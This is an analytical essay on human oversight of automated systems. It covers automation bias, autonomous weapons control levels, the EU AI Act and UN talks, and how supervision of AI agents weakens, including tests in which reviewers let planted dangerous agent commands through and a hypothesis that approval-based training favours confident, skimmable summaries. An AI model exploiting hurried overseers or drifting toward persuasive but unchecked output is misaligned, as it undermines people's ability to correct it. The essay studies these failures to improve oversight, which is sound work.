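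Most remedies that force people to deliberate take up the time that a fast system is supposed to save. An operator who handles 100 recommendations an hour has 36 seconds for each. Adding a 30-second pause to every recommendation would cut the number to about 55 an hour. If only the ten most doubtful recommendations included the pause, the operator could still handle about 92, but the aid would have to identify those ten.

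Forced reflection could prevent verification when the operator has only ten seconds. If the operator needs eight seconds to compare the label with a flight plan, spending five seconds on an independent first answer leaves too little time for the comparison. Training doesn't use any of the ten seconds, and it may persuade the operator to spend eight of them on the flight plan. But it can't help an operator who has no flight plan, or whose check takes longer than ten seconds.

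## Proposals for the supervisor's role

Training can't help an operator who has less time than a check takes. Other people decide how much time the operator gets, how many cases to send and whether the machine waits for an answer. Researchers, lawyers and diplomats disagree about how much those people can reasonably ask of an operator, and they have argued about it most in the case of weapons.

### Sharkey's five levels

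In his paper for the UN talks, Sharkey divided the control of weapons into five levels, from full human control to none. They condense the ten-level scale that engineers use.

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
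| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it | Unacceptable |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without a person | Unacceptable |

Sharkey rejects level 3, management by consent, because he thinks operators come to trust the computer's answer and stop looking for information that contradicts it. He rejects level 4, management by exception, because the veto period is too short to allow for doubt and the attack goes ahead unless someone intervenes. The laws of war protect civilians by requiring attackers to presume, when in doubt, that a person is a civilian, and he argues that a veto undermines such presumptions.

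He ends with five conditions for meaningful control. A commander or operator should fully understand the target area and its context at the time of the attack. They should be able to notice and respond to anything that has changed since the attack was planned. They should take an active mental part in the attack. They should have enough time to deliberate about what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what unintended harm might follow. They should also be able to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

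These conditions closely follow his description of level 1, so a list of targets is acceptable only if its user understands the situation about as well as someone who had found the targets without it. That is a demanding standard, since a gunner who fires at a grid reference 20 kilometres away doesn't fully understand the target area either.

### Choosing from a list and approving one target

The evidence for treating level 2 so differently from level 3 is thin. Sharkey cites one experiment against level 3, Cummings's work on redirecting Tomahawk missiles. But in the version that Cummings and Guerlain described, the computer ranked several missiles and the students chose one, which is closer to level 2. The students also did not have to judge whether the target was legitimate. If the experiment counts against anything on Sharkey's scale, it counts against the ranked list, which he does call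 "particularly problematic".

None of the other experiments compared a list with a single recommendation while keeping the time and evidence the same. The icing experiment gives Sharkey some support, since wrong commands hurt pilots' performance more than wrong reports about where the ice was. People may check more when they have to work something out themselves. But Manzey's students, who had time to check, mostly rejected a wrong diagnosis even though the aid offered no other.

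An operator given a list of five targets may also compare them with each other without asking the most important question, which is whether any of them is legitimate. Suppose 3% of the targets a program suggests are wrong. An operator who picks the most valuable-looking target from a list without checking it has the same 3% chance of attacking a wrong one as an operator who approves a single suggestion unread. The chance is higher if wrong targets tend to look valuable, as a school would if the database labeled it a headquarters.

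A better dividing line would be whether the operator has the time and independent information to check a target. An analyst with half an hour and recent satellite images is better able to approve one building than an analyst with ten seconds is to choose among five. Sharkey partly agrees, since he warns that people choosing from a list may overlook an illegitimate target if they are short of time or distracted, but he rejects level 3 however much time the operator has.

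Sharkey's objection to a short veto is stronger as a legal argument than as a psychological one. The two experiments by Ruff and colleagues gave conflicting results on whether people supervise better under management by consent, so there is little reason to think that a veto makes them check less. A veto does change the outcome when they can't decide, because the attack then goes ahead. The Patriot shootdowns he cites are weak evidence about vetoes, because the crew that shot down the F/A-18 apparently did not expect the system to fire at all.

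In missile defence, though, inaction is risky, because the missile may be about to hit a city. To address this, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) keep Sharkey's levels with slight changes but propose replacing the single cutoff with "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes the weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it will perform its tasks, and the "then" part states which level of human control the law requires. They have since argued that strict control should be the default, with exceptions only where states agree on them for particular weapons and uses. States could then allow a ship to fire automatically at incoming missiles without also allowing automatic attacks on buildings.

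### Control before the attack

Campaigners usually call what Sharkey wants "meaningful human control". Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British campaign group, coined the phrase. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper by Roff and Moyes for delegates to the UN talks, starts from two premises. The first is that most people think it is unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates they should, without clearly understanding the situation, isn't really in control.

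The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) accepts that weapons need meaningful human control but denies that anyone has to exercise it during the attack. Someone who sets an office thermostat in the morning controls the temperature all day, even though the thermostat has no information about their reasons. He argues that a commander can likewise control a weapon by deciding beforehand where it may go, how long it may operate, what it carries and what it may attack.

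His main example is an anti-tank weapon that finds its targets by radar, sound and ground vibrations. Its sensors can distinguish a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or heavy farm machinery. A responsible commander would therefore keep it away from farmland and building sites, or use it only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be working.

Deciding earlier avoids much of the trouble that operators have at a console. Planners can take hours, consult each other and look for information that didn't come from the weapon's own sensors. But the limits they set are only as good as their knowledge of the area. Suppose the weapon attacks 95% of the tanks it encounters and 20% of the bulldozers. If it encounters 20 tanks and one bulldozer, about 1% of its attacks will hit a bulldozer. If all but one of the tanks have left by the time it arrives, and ten bulldozers are there clearing rubble,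 about 68% will. This can happen without any careless decision if the situation changes after the planning, which Sharkey's second condition is meant to guard against.

An outdated record can cause the same problem, as the strike on Minab shows. The rules can also be wrong. Engineers wrote Patriot's rules in advance, presumably without having to decide in seconds, but the criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were still too broad. So prior limits need testing and expiry dates, and Wood's case is most convincing for weapons that operate for a short time in a small area with few civilians. He assumes that commanders act in good faith, and he excludes weapons that keep learning while in use.

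Wood also argues that requiring direct control over each attack would ban weapons that few people object to, including anti-missile systems that defend ships and vehicles, and he calls the requirement a ban in disguise. This criticism fairly applies to Sharkey's rejection of level 5, which makes no exception for defence against missiles. Offensive weapons with a fully autonomous mode are also in use. According to Heller (2023), armed forces had used them in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, and both sides were using them in Ukraine.

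Others share Wood's view that control can come earlier. *Autonomous control is human control* (2018), a post on the Red Cross (ICRC) blog, defines control as any human or technical measures that keep an operation within the law and the commander's intent, whether or not a person is in the loop. The Red Cross itself has called for binding rules. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, considers meaningful human control useless as a standard without a more precise definition, and proposes judging weapons by time, geography and discernment.

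In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Cummings uses research on hurried decisions to reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Sharkey. One of her examples is a 1994 incident in which American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq. She argues that people under time pressure fail to weigh all the relevant information, so an autonomous weapon might in theory identify targets more accurately. She proposes replacing human control at the moment of attack with certification, in which people establish beforehand that the weapon works well enough. Both conclusions are compatible with the evidence about people. Which is better depends on how often the machine is wrong, which experiments on human bias can't show.

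The philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, worries that testing a weapon together with its operators can make human control an illusion. For example, operators might keep distrusting correct identifications whenever something nearby looks like a school bus. If the developers removed that object from the display, the operators would agree with the machine more often and be right more often. But they would agree partly because the developers had removed their reason for doubt, and they wouldn't see the object even when it really was a school bus.

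If tests contain almost no machine errors, a display that leads operators to agree automatically will get an excellent score. Developers could reduce this problem by including many wrong identifications in the tests and counting how many the operators reject.

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, argue against autonomous weapons even if those weapons follow the rules of war better than people do. Neither better software nor a person who approves every target by reflex would resolve that objection. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) takes a position between Sharkey's and Wood's. It proposes prohibiting weapons that no one supervises but allowing some that a person can override, under strict conditions.

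### False reassurance and misplaced blame

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that people generally can't provide the oversight the policies require. He argues that the policies therefore do harm, because an agency can adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm and point to the human reviewer as protection. Green told the Financial Times that overseers often have a tight schedule and many cases to review (Hindi, 2025, in *Green*).

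One proposal would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public approves it.

Green's claim that reviewers can't catch errors is too strong as a general claim. The West Point cadets rejected most wrong advice about aircraft, and Manzey's students caught most wrong diagnoses, but most of Anthropic's testers let a dangerous command through. These results vary so much that an agency has no basis for assuming its own reviewers will catch errors, so Green's demand for evidence is still reasonable.

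Supervision can also determine who gets the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that the nearest human operator can absorb blame much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, except that this protects the technology and the organisation behind it instead of people.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room instruments did not directly show how much water was left, and the operators, thinking there was too much, shut off pumps that the automatic system had started. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Yet managers had known for weeks about problems with the clogged pipe that started the accident and had chosen to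 keep the reactor running.

Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver was clearly at fault, but the company had given her the job of watching a machine and rarely intervening. Bainbridge thought people could not do that kind of job well for long.

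The operator does not always take all the blame. The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss also criticised Patriot's classification rules and the crew's training. Elish's argument is still a useful corrective to the experiments in which accountability made students more careful, because those students could check the aid. Punishing an operator who had no way to check won't make the next one more accurate, and may discourage the employer from fixing the system.

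### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to design them so that overseers can understand their limits, watch for anomalies, interpret their output, and override or stop them. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that governance frameworks barely address whether people can realistically do all this at each decision.

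Awareness of automation bias probably helps somewhat, since Skitka's lesson about it reduced commission errors, though not omission errors. Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Separate checks are important because Skitka's pairs, who worked together, did no better than students working alone.

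These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The Act does not cover military systems.

The US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Wood quotes its requirements that trained operators be able to readily understand a weapon, see its status, and turn its functions on and off through clear procedures. The policy doesn't require a person to approve each attack. It requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but exempts some supervised systems that defend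 bases, ships and vehicles against sudden attacks. An air-defence operator is therefore likely to supervise an exempt system.

Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in US policy for civilian agencies. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over military decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

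There is still no treaty on autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, the members of the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a review conference in Geneva without agreeing to negotiate one. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 98 states supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. But the 128 members decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed. The US preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons.

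The conference instead gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate". States will decide only after the group's work whether the instrument will be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate and again asked for rules that preserve meaningful human control.

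The experts now use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood thinks the older term had probably become too political for some states. The new phrase leaves open nearly everything that Sharkey and Wood disagree about, because a state can argue that a ten-second veto, or no veto, suits the context. Neither Article 14 nor the US policy sets a minimum time for a decision or a maximum number of cases per person.

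### Designing AI agents around the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument about lost practice to AI agents, summarising it as "oversight degrades the overseer". The supervisor is often also the user, who wants the task finished and has to approve requests while keeping track of a long plan.

They also suggest that careless approval could make agents worse. Developers train and evaluate some AI systems on people's reactions. If tired users approve anything that reads well, training may favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careful checking even less likely. This proposed mechanism is plausible, but they did not measure it.

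Their evidence that supervision itself erodes people's abilities is also uneven. Some of it comes from developers' own accounts, and some from research on other tasks, such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Manzey's first experiment gives more direct evidence that automation can harm manual skill, but not that it makes people worse at spotting a wrong recommendation.

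Mitchell and colleagues divide the work between developers, who should design agents that people can supervise, and employers, who should organise the job so that people can do it. Developers could limit what an agent may do without permission, have software check whatever needs no judgement, and group related actions so that a person reviews them together. Employers could schedule breaks and rotate staff, have people regularly do the work without AI, and drop targets that reward fast approval. They could also make sure that whoever approves the output doesn't benefit from it.

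Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, but an overseer who has learned where to look would produce the same pattern. They also suggest planting errors, which would be more informative. They acknowledge that all such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to rate employees.

Automated checks could also leave people with little to add. Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the planted dangerous commands, while testers refused 13.6%. If the two made mistakes independently, using both would let through about 9.5% of such commands, compared with 11% for the automated check alone. People would add more if they reviewed only the cases that need knowledge the software lacks, such as whether the user still wants an old folder.

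Mitchell and colleagues reply to the objection that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act. They also doubt that better-aligned AI will make supervision unnecessary, because failures are unavoidable in systems that serve people with different and sometimes conflicting needs. This is a good reason to keep some way of correcting an agent, but a weaker reason to make a person approve each step.

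*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers already try to anticipate failures and configure an agent before giving it a task, then revise its plan before it starts. This is Wood's approach applied where mistakes are usually less serious. It has a similar weakness, because some developers treat the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do.

### Four choices and who pays for them

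An organisation can slow the machine down if its supervisors can't check the output in time. For strikes on buildings, this means attacking fewer targets per day, which mainly disadvantages the military. For an incoming missile, delay endangers the people underneath it. With an AI agent, the user loses time. Reading 200 requests a day for 30 seconds each takes an hour and 40 minutes, which is why many people turn the requests off. Slowing down is easiest to justify when waiting does little harm and a mistake would be irreversible. Supervisors also need something to check besides the machine's label, or they will only have more time to look at the label.

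Limiting the number of cases each person reviews doesn't require slowing the system, but it costs the employer money. Suppose an office receives 300 algorithmic decisions a day and a proper check takes ten minutes. That is 50 hours of checking, or ten people who each check for five hours. Two people working the same hours would have only two minutes per case. If the employer sets the limit but doesn't hire the other eight, applicants wait longer for a decision. Under a rule that requires "human review" without specifying a workload, the employer can assign all 300 cases to two people.

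Moving judgement earlier takes more work from planners and engineers, who have to anticipate failures and set limits. The organisation loses some flexibility, because a weapon confined to one valley for one hour can't attack targets elsewhere, and an agent without access to a database can't repair it. The remaining risk falls on people the planners didn't expect to be there, like the bulldozer drivers in the earlier example. They have no say in the limits, so somebody should have to confirm shortly before use that the planners' assumptions still hold.

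An organisation can also stop counting the human as a safeguard. Suppose a regulator allows one serious error per 1,000 actions and the machine makes three. A developer who assumes that supervisors catch 90% of errors can report 0.3 and pass. If supervisors really catch 14%, about 2.6 errors get through, which is over the limit. If the regulator gives no credit for supervision unless its effect has been measured, the developer has to improve the machine, pay for realistic tests of the supervisors, or keep the product off the market. This rule may delay products that would have helped users.

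Under such a rule, the operator can stay at the console and may sometimes catch a mistake that nobody foresaw. But the employer should then stop holding the operator responsible for preventing every accident. Otherwise the operator still takes the blame for missing errors that the safety calculation did not depend on them to catch.
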